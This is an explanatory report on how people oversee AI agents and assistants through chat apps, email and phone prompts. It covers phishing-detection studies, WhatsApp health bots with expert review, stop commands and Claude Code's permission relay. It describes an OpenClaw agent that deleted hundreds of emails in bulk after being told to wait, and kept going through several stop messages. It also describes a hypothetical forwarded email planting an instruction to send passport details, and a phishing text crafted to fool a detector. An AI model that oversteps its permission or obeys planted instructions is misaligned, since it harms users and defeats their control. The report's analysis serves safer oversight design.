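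| All texts, people aged 65 and over | 71.0% | 94.2% |

Most of the improvement came from people becoming less suspicious of genuine messages. This matters for agents too, because someone who ignores real approval requests gets little use from an agent.

After reading the explanation, people still disagreed with the AI in 90 of 1,250 judgments (7.2%), and the AI was right in all 90. In 72 of these cases, people thought a genuine text was phishing, often because they distrusted shortened links or preferred to be cautious. This mistake could make them miss a delivery notice. In the other 18, they believed a phishing text and could have lost money.

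The explanation came with a button for a detailed report. Most participants (68%) wanted the button to stay available, but 78% never pressed it. If an agent sends a one-line summary with a link to the full itinerary, many people may likewise want the link but never open it.

Wang and colleagues ran a second study with 50 other people to see what happens when the AI is wrong. They used the same ten texts and added a phishing message that they had written, after several attempts, to get SmishX to call it legitimate. Before seeing the AI's verdict, 24 people correctly thought this message was phishing. After reading the explanation, 18 of them changed their minds. According to the study's slides, none of the other 26 switched to the right answer, so the share of people who were right fell from 48% to 12%.

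Deferring to the AI was reasonable, because SmishX was right about the other ten texts and people who accept its verdict will usually do better than people who rely on their own judgment. But its mistaken explanation came in the same form as its correct ones, so people had no warning that this case was different. Their trust may have suited the system's average performance without helping them judge this message. This result comes from a single message, so the rate could differ a good deal with others.

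People might defer to the AI even more outside the experiment. Participants knew the study was about phishing, and they had to commit to their own verdict before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to defend. Someone who sees the AI's verdict first may never form a separate opinion.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SmishX should still say plainly when a text is likely to be phishing. Instead of calling other texts legitimate, it would say that it had found no strong evidence of phishing and advise the user to check through official channels. They have not tested this. An agent could make the same distinction by reporting "I found a seat on the 14th, but I couldn't confirm the refund terms", so that the traveller knows what most needs checking.

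### One request by email

Suppose the traveller deals with the agent only by email. At nine in the morning, they forward the original booking and ask for a flight home on Saturday for no more than $400. The agent takes the booking reference from the forwarded message, searches for seats and replies with a draft change. The draft gives the full date, both airports, the times, the price and the refund conditions. It also lists two cheaper flights the agent rejected because they involve a night in an airport.

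The traveller reads it that evening and answers "Yes, book the 9:15." Before paying, the agent has to check that the seat is still available at the same price. If the fare has risen to $430, the approval no longer covers it and the agent should ask again. If the seat is available and the price hasn't changed, the agent buys the ticket, and the airline emails its own confirmation, which the traveller can compare with the draft.

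Email has room for a full draft and gives the traveller time to read it. It also keeps a record of the traveller's request, the agent's proposal and what the traveller approved. If the ticket is wrong, the thread will usually show whether the agent misunderstood the request or the traveller overlooked the date.

The delay may cost more than the check is worth. In the earlier example, reading the full itinerary saved $7.20 on average and took attention worth $1. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the fare will rise by $80 before evening. Waiting then costs

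0.10 × $80 = $8

on average, which is more than the check saves. A traveller who can't look at email until evening would do better to approve a shorter message at once, unless the airline will hold the fare. These figures are invented, but the same calculation shows why email is better for a booking next month than for one this afternoon.

A crowded inbox makes it hard to predict when someone will read a request. For *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), a field experiment on phishing, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues emailed 12,639 addresses at a large organisation. After removing unreliable records, they counted 2,375 people who opened the email in just over two days. The true rate among active users was higher, because many of the addresses belonged to former or part-time staff and the software missed people whose email programs block images. Even so, an agent shouldn't take silence as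 consent, because the user may have refused, may not have seen the request or may be waiting to get home and read it properly.

People can fake an email address, so a reply in the same thread is somewhat better evidence of who is writing than a new message. But someone who has broken into the traveller's email account can also reply in the thread. For an expensive purchase, the operator could have the traveller confirm in an app that requires a separate log-in.

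A genuine message from the user can also contain a stranger's instructions. The traveller might forward an email from a hotel that contains a line telling any AI system to send the guest's passport details to a certain address. A person would see that this line isn't part of the traveller's request, but a language model takes in the request and the email together as text and may follow instructions in either. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that reads an inbox is exposed to it whichever channel the user gives instructions through. The emails themselves can also be at risk when the user supervises the agent through another channel. In one case, an agent supervised over WhatsApp deleted messages from its user's inbox.

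An approval step can stop such an attack if the request shows what the agent is about to send and to whom. The traveller would have a fair chance of spotting the problem in a full draft with the recipient's address and the attached passport, but not in a request that only says "Reply to hotel?"

The traveller's request is only an illustration, and none of the experiments described here tested the same agent both by email and through another channel. A fair comparison would need to include an email as short as the text message, to separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the extra detail.

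### Reading email on a phone or a computer

People may read the same approval email differently on a phone than on a computer, since the phone's screen is smaller and they may be on the move. Experiments on deceptive messages have compared the two devices, but their results conflict.

*Slow the scroll* (Tutella, 2024) describes two field experiments by Liao, Sundar and colleagues. In the second, 241 students viewed false news items and phishing emails on their own phones or computers. Those on computers were more likely to click the malicious links, though New Atlas reports that those on phones spent less time on the phishing emails and that the two groups expressed similar levels of suspicion.

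Phone users therefore seem to have been safer without being more careful. Liao suggests that opening a link is more of a nuisance on a phone, because it means switching apps, and that computer users may rely on their antivirus software. If so, phone users would not have the same advantage when an agent asks for approval, because designers usually make it as easy as possible to press "Approve", and nothing would offset the risk of reading less.

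Research by Ilany-Tzur and Fink, described by IT Brew (2025), also suggests that people behave more safely on phones than on computers. They examined nearly 500,000 requests for web addresses and found that those from phones tended to go to safer sites. They then interrupted people doing an online task with a phishing message in a pop-up window. Phone users were 2.67 times as likely as computer users to avoid the link in one experiment and 4.43 times as likely in another. However, people may close a pop-up because it interrupts them, without considering whether it is genuine.

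Zhuo and colleagues found the opposite in the experiment with 12,639 addresses. Their email told staff that the system was holding a message for them and offered a link to release it. Among those who opened the email on an identifiable device, 18.6% of phone users clicked the link (135 of 726), compared with 14.1% of computer users (88 of 626). The researchers also randomly assigned staff to one of three versions of the link.

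| How the link appeared | Phone users who clicked | Computer users who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| The full web address | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| A button | 20.2% | 10.9% |
| Linked words | 26.9% | 18.5% |

Phone users clicked more than computer users when a button or linked words hid the suspicious address, but the device made no detectable difference when the address was visible. People can reveal a hidden address on a computer by resting the pointer on the link. On a phone they have to press and hold the link, which fewer people know how to do and which risks opening it by accident.

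The evidence for this plausible explanation is thin. People chose their own devices, so those who read work email on a phone may differ from those who read it at a desk. The study also left out nearly half the records because its software couldn't tell which device Apple Mail users had. By these figures, hiding the address raised click rates by about 8 percentage points more on phones than on computers, a barely significant difference (p ≈ .04). *A Large-Scale Study of Device and Link Presentation in Email Phishing Susceptibility* (2024), which appears to be the published version, reports no significant difference between phones and computers, but still finds that people click more when linked words hide the address.

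The effect of hiding the address is therefore better established than the effect of the device. It appeared even in a pilot with the organisation's own IT staff, who should have known better. Of the people who opened the email, 3 of 79 clicked when they could see the real address, compared with 11 of 56 when the link displayed a familiar internal address but led somewhere else.

An approval email can also hide details, by putting the fare conditions behind a "View details" link or showing a display name instead of the address that will receive the money. A chat app can hide them by cutting off a preview. Showing the date, price and recipient above the button would help on either device, though the bank experiments suggest that some people will still press the button without reading them.

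## WhatsApp health assistants with experts behind them

When users can't check a message well, an expert can check it for them. Two WhatsApp health assistants in India work this way. CataractBot answers questions from people having cataract surgery, and ASHABot answers questions from village health workers. Both only give information, so neither is an agent that acts for its users. But in both, an AI answers at once and a busy expert may review the answer later. Researchers also asked users of both assistants what they trusted and why.

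### From question to corrected answer

*CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that Microsoft Research built with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. The software sorts each question as medical or practical, then finds the three most relevant passages in documents chosen by the hospital. GPT-4 writes an answer from those passages alone. If they don't contain the answer, the assistant replies that it doesn't know. The reply arrives in about ten seconds with a question mark to show that no expert has checked it. When one user asked whether the patient could eat oily food, the AI advised keeping to the usual diet.

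The patient's surgeon then receives the question, the AI's answer and its sources, and must say whether the answer is "accurate and complete". The question mark changes to a green tick if the surgeon chooses "Yes", or to a red cross if they choose "No", in which case the assistant tells the user to wait for a correction. The surgeon can type the correction in shorthand. In this case, the surgeon warned that oily food could cause "cough n strain on d eyes". GPT-4 merges the correction with its first answer and sends the user the result with a green tick. Users could easily overlook a changed icon on an old message, so the assistant also sends a new message saying that an expert has checked the answer.

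Hospital coordinators review practical questions in the same way. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a second expert. A senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to the hospital's documents, so the AI can use them next time.

After the pilot, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues ran a 24-week study at the same hospital. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024) reports the results, and their journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (2025), gives further figures. The table compares both studies with the trial of ASHABot.

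| | CataractBot pilot | CataractBot follow-up | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asking | 19 patients, 30 relatives or other attendants | 154 patients, 164 attendants | 20 health workers |
| People reviewing | 4 doctors, 2 coordinators | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators | 15 nurse-midwives |
| Length of use | About two weeks each | 24 weeks in all | 107 days |
| Messages from users | 343 | 1,992 | 1,761 |
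| What experts had to review | Every medical or practical answer | Every medical or practical answer | Only questions the AI couldn't answer |
| Average delay | 163 minutes | 160 minutes | 59 hours |
| Result of review | Experts rejected 29% of answers | Experts rejected 18% of answers | 19 of 264 questions got an agreed answer |

In the follow-up, nearly half of the 319 rejected answers were "I don't know" replies rather than false statements. Fewer than 8% of the corrections to medical answers changed a fact, and most added something the AI had left out. Experts corrected 301 of the rejected answers, and the other 18 kept a red cross without a correction. Another 131 answers kept their question marks because nobody reviewed them. Almost all of these were answers to practical questions, which tended to pile up the day before surgery, when families wanted to know what time to come in.

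The delay didn't bother most people, but one attendant pointed out that a patient needs eye drops every two hours, so advice about the drops is useless if it takes longer than that. Reviewing the work afterwards would be riskier with an agent that buys plane tickets, for example, because the airline may not refund them, whereas a doctor can correct a message.

### What a green tick is worth

Doctors see only the AI's first answer, so no doctor has read the corrected version, even though it carries a green tick. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 randomly chosen corrected answers and found that GPT-4 had included the correction properly in every one. By a common rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore 3/60, or 5%. The merging step seems fairly reliable, but a hospital might want a tighter limit for advice about medicines.

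The tick also reflects one doctor's opinion. One surgeon approved an answer saying patients could wash their hair ten days after the operation, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the assistant's documents, and the assistant then told people "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days".

Experts may also have approved some answers without much thought. According to the journal article, they marked 48 of the 241 "I don't know" replies as accurate and complete. Some of those questions may have been impossible to answer, but in other cases experts may have chosen "Yes" just because it was the quickest way to clear the message.

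The share of answers that experts approved rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to better answers, which must explain some of it, because "I don't know" replies became about 8 percentage points less common. Approval fatigue could explain part of the rest. In the pilot, a doctor who thought the answers had improved also said, "I am mostly just saying yes." Planting a few wrong answers, as the bank experiments did with account numbers, would show how carefully the doctors were still reading.

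The hospital group now uses the assistant in three cities. According to Microsoft's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, the assistant can reuse an answer that an expert approved for a similar question, and it then asks the patient whether that answers theirs. This saves the doctors work but leaves patients to judge whether their case is the same.

### When experts see only the failures

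ASHABot's users are Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), volunteers with three or four weeks of training who visit pregnant women and new babies at home in rural Rajasthan. Their supervisors are nurse-midwives who cover several villages each and have little time to review messages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) therefore sent the nurse-midwives only the questions that GPT-4 had failed to answer from its documents. Once at least three had replied, the software combined their answers, by majority vote if they disagreed, and passed the result on.

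This rarely worked. The software asked nurse-midwives to take a question 6,915 times, and they accepted 1,491 times. Questions got 2.3 replies on average, when three were required, and by the time an agreed answer came, the ASHA had usually found one elsewhere. Nurse-midwives got nothing for the extra work. The written record, which helps users, can also make experts reluctant to contribute. Some nurse-midwives didn't want a record of what they didn't know, and a doctor who reviewed answers for CataractBot felt a need to be "very lawyer-like" in writing.

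WhatsApp's 24-hour limit on free text can make a late answer harder to deliver. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026), a study of a maternal health chatbot in Nigeria, explains that only a message from the user restarts the 24 hours. An expert's correction that comes after 59 hours might therefore have to be sent as a template or wait until the user writes again.

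A more serious weakness is that no nurse-midwife saw the 1,348 clinical questions that the AI did answer. In a pilot, field staff judged 9 of 299 such answers inaccurate, or 3%. At that rate, the ASHAs would have received

0.03 × 1,348 ≈ 40

inaccurate answers. The real number may be lower, since the team had corrected the errors it knew about and staff monitored the chats. But 17 of the 18 ASHAs who gave interviews had noticed nothing inconsistent. The other had noticed two things, and the AI was right about both.

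At first, ASHAs checked the assistant by asking it questions they already knew the answers to, comparing its replies with their handbooks, or asking a doctor. As the answers kept proving correct, they checked less. A lower chance of error justifies fewer checks, but only if the possible loss stays the same. One ASHA had accidentally given two babies each other's vaccines. The AI told her she could give the missed ones the following month, and she relaxed. She said she would otherwise have kept going back to their homes to make sure they were all right. A question like that warrants a second opinion, even if the assistant has been reliable.

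### What users said they trusted

Trust transfer happens when people's confidence in a known organisation or service extends to something new that they reach through it. Six CataractBot users told Ramjee and colleagues that they trusted the bot because they trusted the hospital, whose name appeared on the WhatsApp account with a verification badge. One user said, "Basically the trust only came when I saw the green tick mark". Others trusted the bot because they trusted the doctors.

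Users trusted the AI less when no doctor had checked its answers. Four people said that seeing a doctor correct it made them doubt its unchecked answers, and some searched Google for urgent answers while they waited. Their trust was fairly well calibrated, because it depended on whether a doctor had approved the answer.

ASHABot's welcome messages named the state health ministry and Khushi Baby, a charity the ASHAs already knew. One ASHA said that "whatever the government says is correct". ASHAs said they would tend to believe the assistant over their nurse-midwife. But the ASHA who used the assistant most asked her nurse-midwife when it contradicted her belief about iron tablets, and she accepted the nurse-midwife's answer, which was wrong.

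Users of both assistants liked WhatsApp because it was easy and familiar, but neither study reports anyone trusting the assistant because it was on WhatsApp. Ramjee and colleagues link WhatsApp to only one effect on trust, which was negative. ASHAs already used WhatsApp groups with their supervisors and Khushi Baby, so some assumed that the assistant would pass on their names along with their questions. One was afraid to ask about domestic violence.

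These findings don't isolate trust transfer, because every participant got the AI, the expert review, the organisation's name and WhatsApp together. The interviewers had also helped to build the assistants, so participants may have held back criticism out of politeness.

Other studies suggest that an organisation's name can inspire trust without WhatsApp. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, British patients considered a mental health app trustworthy partly because it came through the National Health Service. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) asked people in Singapore how much they trusted different fact-checkers. On a seven-point scale, the government averaged 5.45, news outlets 5.01 and AI systems 4.51. These ratings measure stated trust, and people may respond differently to an actual answer with one of these names on it. A test of WhatsApp's own effect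 would randomly assign people to WhatsApp or a website and keep the name and answers the same.

### The same assistant on WhatsApp and elsewhere

The closest comparison is *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (Cook, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which offered 150 UK adults a chatbot called Brisa for 28 days, on WhatsApp or a website. Participants chose the channel, and 83% chose WhatsApp. Among those who used Brisa, WhatsApp users averaged 2.46 conversations and website users 1.87, but the difference was not significant (p = .15).

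This null result is weak evidence that the channel makes no difference. The averages imply that only about 15 of the 111 active users were on the website, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 fewer conversations on WhatsApp to 1.4 more. People who chose WhatsApp may also have differed from those who didn't, and they got reminders inside the chat in the last of the three rounds. In the exit survey, 80% said they could trust the accuracy of Brisa's responses, but Cook and colleagues don't break this down by channel.

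Brisa also used expert review differently, with doctors approving its script and answers in advance. If someone asked a question that those answers didn't cover, an AI drafted an answer for doctors to review later. The user never saw the draft, which kept unchecked AI answers from reaching users but also left the person who asked without an answer to that question.

In two other comparisons, people also used WhatsApp more than the alternative, though neither study compared trust in an AI between channels. *Feasibility and effect of adding a concurrent parental component*, a randomised trial of a school wellness programme with no AI assistant, found that parents responded more on WhatsApp than in a purpose-built app. Only two of seven outcomes improved in the WhatsApp group, and one of seven in the app group. In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers largely stopped using a dashboard of sensor readings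 within two weeks, then used a WhatsApp chatbot nearly every day. However, they all had the dashboard first, and a chatbot differs from a dashboard in much more than its channel.

### Voice notes and limited literacy

For some people, a familiar app that accepts speech may be the only kind they can use. In the CataractBot pilot, patients who chose English typed 35 questions and spoke none, while those who chose an Indian language typed 8 and spoke 26. One patient who read and wrote Hindi with difficulty asked by voice and listened to the replies. In the follow-up, however, only 94 of 1,992 messages were voice notes, and education made no detectable difference to who sent them. But most of those users had chosen English, so the study included few of the people most likely to need voice.

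Speech recognition also failed often. In the follow-up, ASHABot answered "I don't know" to 27% of spoken questions, about twice the rate for questions overall. It once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a "slow mother-in-law", because the Hindi words sound alike, but it corrected the mistake and answered the right question.

When ASHABot couldn't answer a voice note, it showed the ASHA its transcript of her words. Some ASHAs saw how badly it had transcribed them and stopped using voice for critical questions. One asked her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give because she feared that the assistant would get her words wrong. She doubted its speech recognition without rejecting the whole assistant, which is the specific trust that Lee and See recommend. But the transcript appeared only when the assistant had no answer, so an ASHA could miss a transcription error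 if the reply was plausible. The transcript also helped only ASHAs who could read it.

ASHAs sent 59% of their messages by tapping follow-up questions that the assistant suggested, instead of speaking or typing. Tapping a suggestion is easy for someone who struggles to write, but the suggestions also give the AI a good deal of influence over what people ask.

WhatsApp also excludes some people. Twelve of the 31 patients in the CataractBot pilot had no smartphone or no WhatsApp, so their attendants asked questions on their behalf. New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front Line Women* cites a 2025 government survey in which 64% of rural Indian women could not do basic tasks on a smartphone. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) recommends offering a telephone line alongside WhatsApp for this reason. A phone service would need another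 way to tell callers which answers an expert had checked. One CataractBot user's father understood the tick and the question mark without explanation, but a caller would have to hear "a doctor has not checked this yet" and remember it.

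## The WhatsApp messages that did not stop an agent

An agent that deletes email can do a lot of harm in three minutes, far less time than the health assistants' experts usually took to review an answer. In February 2026, an agent did this to Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab who works on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer (in her case a Mac mini) and takes instructions through chat apps.

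### Four messages in three minutes

Yue had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her post of 23 February on his blog and described her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the chat filled with the commands the agent was running on her computer. One contained a comment about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of emails to keep.

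Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that it did not stop "until I killed all the processes on the host", in a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Killing a process means having the operating system end a running program.

The app was almost certainly WhatsApp. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that Yue made her request in a WhatsApp direct message, and The Verge captions her screenshot as a WhatsApp conversation. Willison writes "WhatsApp or similar". The posts by Yue that they quote don't name the app.

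The best figure for the damage is "hundreds of emails", which the agent told Yue it had trashed and archived in bulk. There is little evidence for larger claims. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands of messages vanished, but her screenshots don't support that. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Yue may have lost little permanently, because archiving only moves an email out of the inbox and email services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

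### Weeks of success on a small inbox

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same routine had worked for weeks on her "toy inbox", a small one with nothing important in it, and this had made her overconfident.

Her trust was reasonable for the toy inbox. Suppose, to invent a number, that she had run 30 sessions there without an error. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the doctors' corrections, she could be fairly confident that the agent failed in no more than 3/30, or 10%, of such sessions. But the toy inbox apparently never triggered the step she blames for the failure, so she would have learned little about that step even from a thousand good sessions. The possible loss had also grown, from emails nobody needed to her real correspondence. Both p and L in the rule for when a check is worth making had therefore changed, and she could not estimate either from her experience with the toy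 inbox.

Yue asked the agent only for suggestions, a narrower permission than many people give, and had not decided to let it delete anything. But she trusted it with access to her real email, which it could read and trash, and only her instruction in the chat restrained it. OpenClaw could also be set to ask the user before running a command, but the commands in the screenshots evidently ran without such a prompt.

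### How the instruction to wait disappeared

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. This text includes the user's instructions, the emails the agent reads, the commands it writes and their results. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a process called compaction. The model then works from the summary and the most recent text, so it no longer has the user's original words unless the summary repeats them.

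The size of the inbox affects whether the agent keeps the instruction. Suppose, for illustration, that the window holds 150,000 words and each email takes up 300. A test inbox of 50 emails uses only 15,000 words, so the instruction stays in the window. A real inbox fills the window after 500 emails, and the software then condenses the earliest part, which includes the instruction. A summary such as "clearing old email, keep list so far as follows" would preserve the task but drop the condition that the agent should wait.

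Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to repeatedly saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail each time. It adds that a rule in the agent's memory file, which OpenClaw keeps outside the conversation, would have survived. After the incident, the agent added a rule to that file requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. Storing the rule there protects it from compaction but doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

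Yue herself blamed compaction, which is plausible, but she did not rule out another cause. When someone suggested that other instructions might have encouraged the agent to act, she replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its files. "Maybe I missed something", she wrote, in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

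The agent's apology is weak evidence against Yue's account that compaction erased her instruction. When she asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But she had repeated the instruction in her question, so the model could have agreed without remembering anything. The agent might also have consulted the transcripts that OpenClaw keeps. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is poor evidence in any case. Checking whether the summary left out the instruction would require the full log, but Yue posted only screenshots.

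Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after 6:01, because by then Yue had given it fresh instructions.

### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did nothing

OpenClaw did have a way to stop the agent from a phone. According to @gguf/claw's *Slash Commands*, a republished copy of OpenClaw's documentation from around the time of the incident, a user could send "/stop" on WhatsApp to abort whatever the agent was doing. OpenClaw's Gateway, the program that passes messages between chat apps and the model, handled the command itself, so "/stop" skipped both the queue of waiting messages and the model.

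The Gateway also accepted six plain words as stop commands: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the old code, which it replaced. The message had to be one of those words alone, although capitalization and surrounding spaces did not matter. None of Yue's messages met this rule, so the Gateway treated them all as ordinary conversation. "Stop" alone would probably have worked, as commenters told her afterwards.

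On 25 February, two days after Yue's post, the developers released a version that changed this (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message that the new version would catch.

| Time | Yue's message | Stop command before the update? | Stop command after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
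| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The new version still compares the whole message with a list, much as SMS services do with their opt-out words. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a help page written after the update, doesn't include "stop deleting my emails" or even "wait", which was one of the original six. Strict matching prevents accidental halts. If any message containing "stop" halted the agent, a traveller's request for a flight with one stop would end the search. But a needless halt usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed request to stop can lead to the loss of an inbox, so a designer could reasonably accept many more false alarms than this list allows.

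Because the Gateway didn't recognise Yue's messages as commands, they could stop the agent only if the model read them in time. In each step of an agent like this, the model reads the text it has and writes a command, the software runs the command, and the result goes back to the model. A message that arrives during a step can't affect that step, and some agents hold it for longer.

Claude Code, a coding agent that can also take messages from chat apps, was not involved in what happened to Yue, but it shows how this can happen. According to Anthropic, its developer, messages that arrive while the agent is busy wait in a queue and reach it together on its next turn. If one turn ran from 5:59 to 6:04, a question and three orders to stop sent during that turn would all reach an agent built this way at 6:04.

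OpenClaw also has a queue, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as handling the messages in a conversation one at a time. According to the later help page, OpenClaw by default adds new messages to the running task the next time it calls the model. Users can instead set it to hold new messages until the task ends, or to abort the task when any new message arrives. With the abort setting, even Yue's question at 6:00 would have stopped the deletions early. Her copy's setting in February isn't known, so her messages may have gone unread, or the model may have read them and continued.

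The screenshots don't settle whether the agent had seen Yue's objection, although some press reports read as if they did. Landymore presents "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it" as the agent brushing off the objection. Willison describes that line as a comment inside a command, a note programmers write to explain what the code does. The agent could have written it without having seen her objection.

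### Stopping the process instead of asking the agent

Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on what the model had read or how it would have responded, which makes it an independent stop control. The "/stop" command is only partly independent. It doesn't depend on how the model responds, but WhatsApp has to deliver it, and OpenClaw's software has to be running properly and recognise it.

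A stop message may also miss programs that an agent has left running in the background while it does something else. The same help page tells users to ask the agent to end these programs, so stopping them depends on the model again. One comment in Yue's screenshots reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop was running in the background, a plain "stop" might have prevented new commands while the loop went on trashing email.

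The damage from a slow stop depends on how fast the agent works. If Yue's agent was trashing 50 emails a minute (an invented rate), it would have trashed 150 in the three minutes between her first message and her last, and another 50 for each minute she took to reach the Mac mini. An agent booking a flight can pay for the ticket in less time than it takes to type "stop", so a check before the purchase protects the traveller better than a faster way to stop the agent.

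### Would a computer have made a difference?

Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, but neither the phone nor WhatsApp seems to have been the cause. If she had typed the same words into WhatsApp on a laptop, the Gateway would have compared them with the same six words and found no match. The deletions would probably have started the same way, because compaction depends on how much text the agent has processed, not on which app carried the instruction.

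A computer might have helped in two other ways. If Yue had been at the Mac mini, she could have killed the processes without having to run to it. OpenClaw's control page, which opens in a web browser, also already had a Stop button that aborted the task directly, so she wouldn't have needed the right phrase. Neither advantage is limited to computers, though. If she had set up remote access to the Mac mini beforehand, she could have ended the processes from her phone.

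Agents have also done damage without WhatsApp. Windows Central describes a destructive deletion by Replit's coding agent during a 12-day programming experiment in 2025. The Daily Star mentions an engineer who connected OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage and found that it had sent more than 500 unwanted messages. These cases make it unlikely that WhatsApp was necessary for Yue's agent to run out of control. None of the three cases shows how often agents run out of control on any channel, and Yue's became famous partly because of her job.

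WhatsApp may still have made the agent harder to stop. A person in a chat will understand any wording of "stop", and nothing in a WhatsApp thread suggests that a program requires one exact word. OpenClaw registered its commands with Discord and Telegram by default, so those apps could suggest them when the user typed a slash. WhatsApp had no such feature, so Yue would have had to know the command already. On Telegram, she might have found "/stop" at 6:01. Here the channel affects oversight without involving trust, but this is an inference from how the apps work, and nobody seems to have tested it with users.

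The chat also helped Yue by showing her the deletions while she was away from the computer. She presumably had OpenClaw's detailed messages turned on. The documentation advises users to turn them off in normal use, and without them most of the commands wouldn't have appeared in the thread. Someone who had followed that advice might not have learned what the agent was doing until they next opened their inbox.

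## Permission prompts sent to a phone

If Summer Yue had set OpenClaw to ask before running commands, it would have waited for her answer before the first deletion. But a prompt on a computer doesn't help much when the user is away. The agent sits idle, or the user turns the prompts off so that it can keep working. Some products therefore send the prompt to the user's phone.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send permission prompts to a phone through a chat app. Anthropic offers connections to Telegram, Discord and iMessage as a preview, and developers can build others. The documentation for this and similar products describes what users can check and permit, but doesn't show how carefully they do so.

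### From the computer to the chat and back

Claude Code is mainly a programming tool, but users can connect it to other services, such as email. Suppose the traveller has connected their email, asks the agent to tell their hotel about the new flight, and goes out for lunch. The agent writes an email and tries to send it. Sending needs approval, so the session pauses and a dialog opens in the terminal, the text window where Claude Code runs.

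Claude Code then generates a request ID of five random letters, such as "qhtmw". It passes the ID to a bridge, a small program on the same computer that connects Claude Code to the delivery channel, in this case Telegram. Anthropic calls the bridge itself a channel. The bridge sends the traveller a description of the action, a preview of its contents and instructions for replying. The traveller texts back "yes qhtmw" or "no qhtmw", and the bridge passes the answer to Claude Code, which applies it only if the ID matches an open request. The dialog on the computer stays open throughout, and if someone answers there first, Claude Code uses that answer and drops the request on the phone.

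The ID settles which request a "yes" is for when two are waiting, which a plain YES by text can't do. The letters never include l, presumably because it looks like a 1, so there are 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible IDs. A session with 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs of prompts, and the chance that any pair shares an ID is about

4,950 / 9,765,625 ≈ 1 in 2,000

If that happens, Claude Code ignores any reply from the phone with the repeated ID, and the user has to answer at the computer.

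The bridge interprets the verdict without using the language model. If the traveller writes "approve it", or "yes" without the ID, the bridge forwards the message to the agent as ordinary conversation and the request stays open. Claude Code therefore only waits when a "yes" isn't recognised. OpenClaw was just as strict about the wording of Yue's messages, but its strictness did harm because the agent kept deleting email after an unrecognised "stop".

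Each verdict covers a single action, so the traveller can't grant a standing permission by text. That keeps the user in control but can produce many prompts, some of them trivial. In Anthropic's walkthrough, a user asks through the bridge for a list of files. The agent lists them without asking for approval, because listing changes nothing, but needs it to send the answer back. Many prompts like that could cause approval fatigue.

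The alternatives to permission prompts involve less supervision. In one mode, an automatic classifier decides instead of prompting the user. Another setting skips most prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in environments the user trusts. Users who can answer prompts from a phone should be less tempted by that setting.

### Who can say yes

The ID shows which request a reply is for, but not who sent the reply. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* warns that anyone who can reply through the bridge can approve the agent's actions, so users should admit only people they trust to do so.

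To connect Telegram, the user sends the bot a message, gets a code back and enters it on the computer. This ties the Telegram account to someone who can use the computer. The user then restricts access to approved accounts, and the bridge silently drops messages from everyone else. Without such a check, strangers could also send the agent instructions.

In a group chat, everyone can read the ID. If the bridge checked only which chat a reply came from, a cousin in the family group could approve the hotel email. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check the individual sender.

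The iMessage bridge requires no pairing code and accepts any message that users send to themselves from a device signed in to their Apple account. If a bridge like this relays permission prompts, a child with an unlocked family tablet signed in to that account could answer one.

Claude Code asks only on the computer, never on the phone, whether the user trusts a project and whether to accept a new server, a program that gives the agent extra tools or connects it to other systems. The bridges are servers of this kind, so nobody can use one bridge to approve another, or allow a new way of controlling the agent after reading only a short message.

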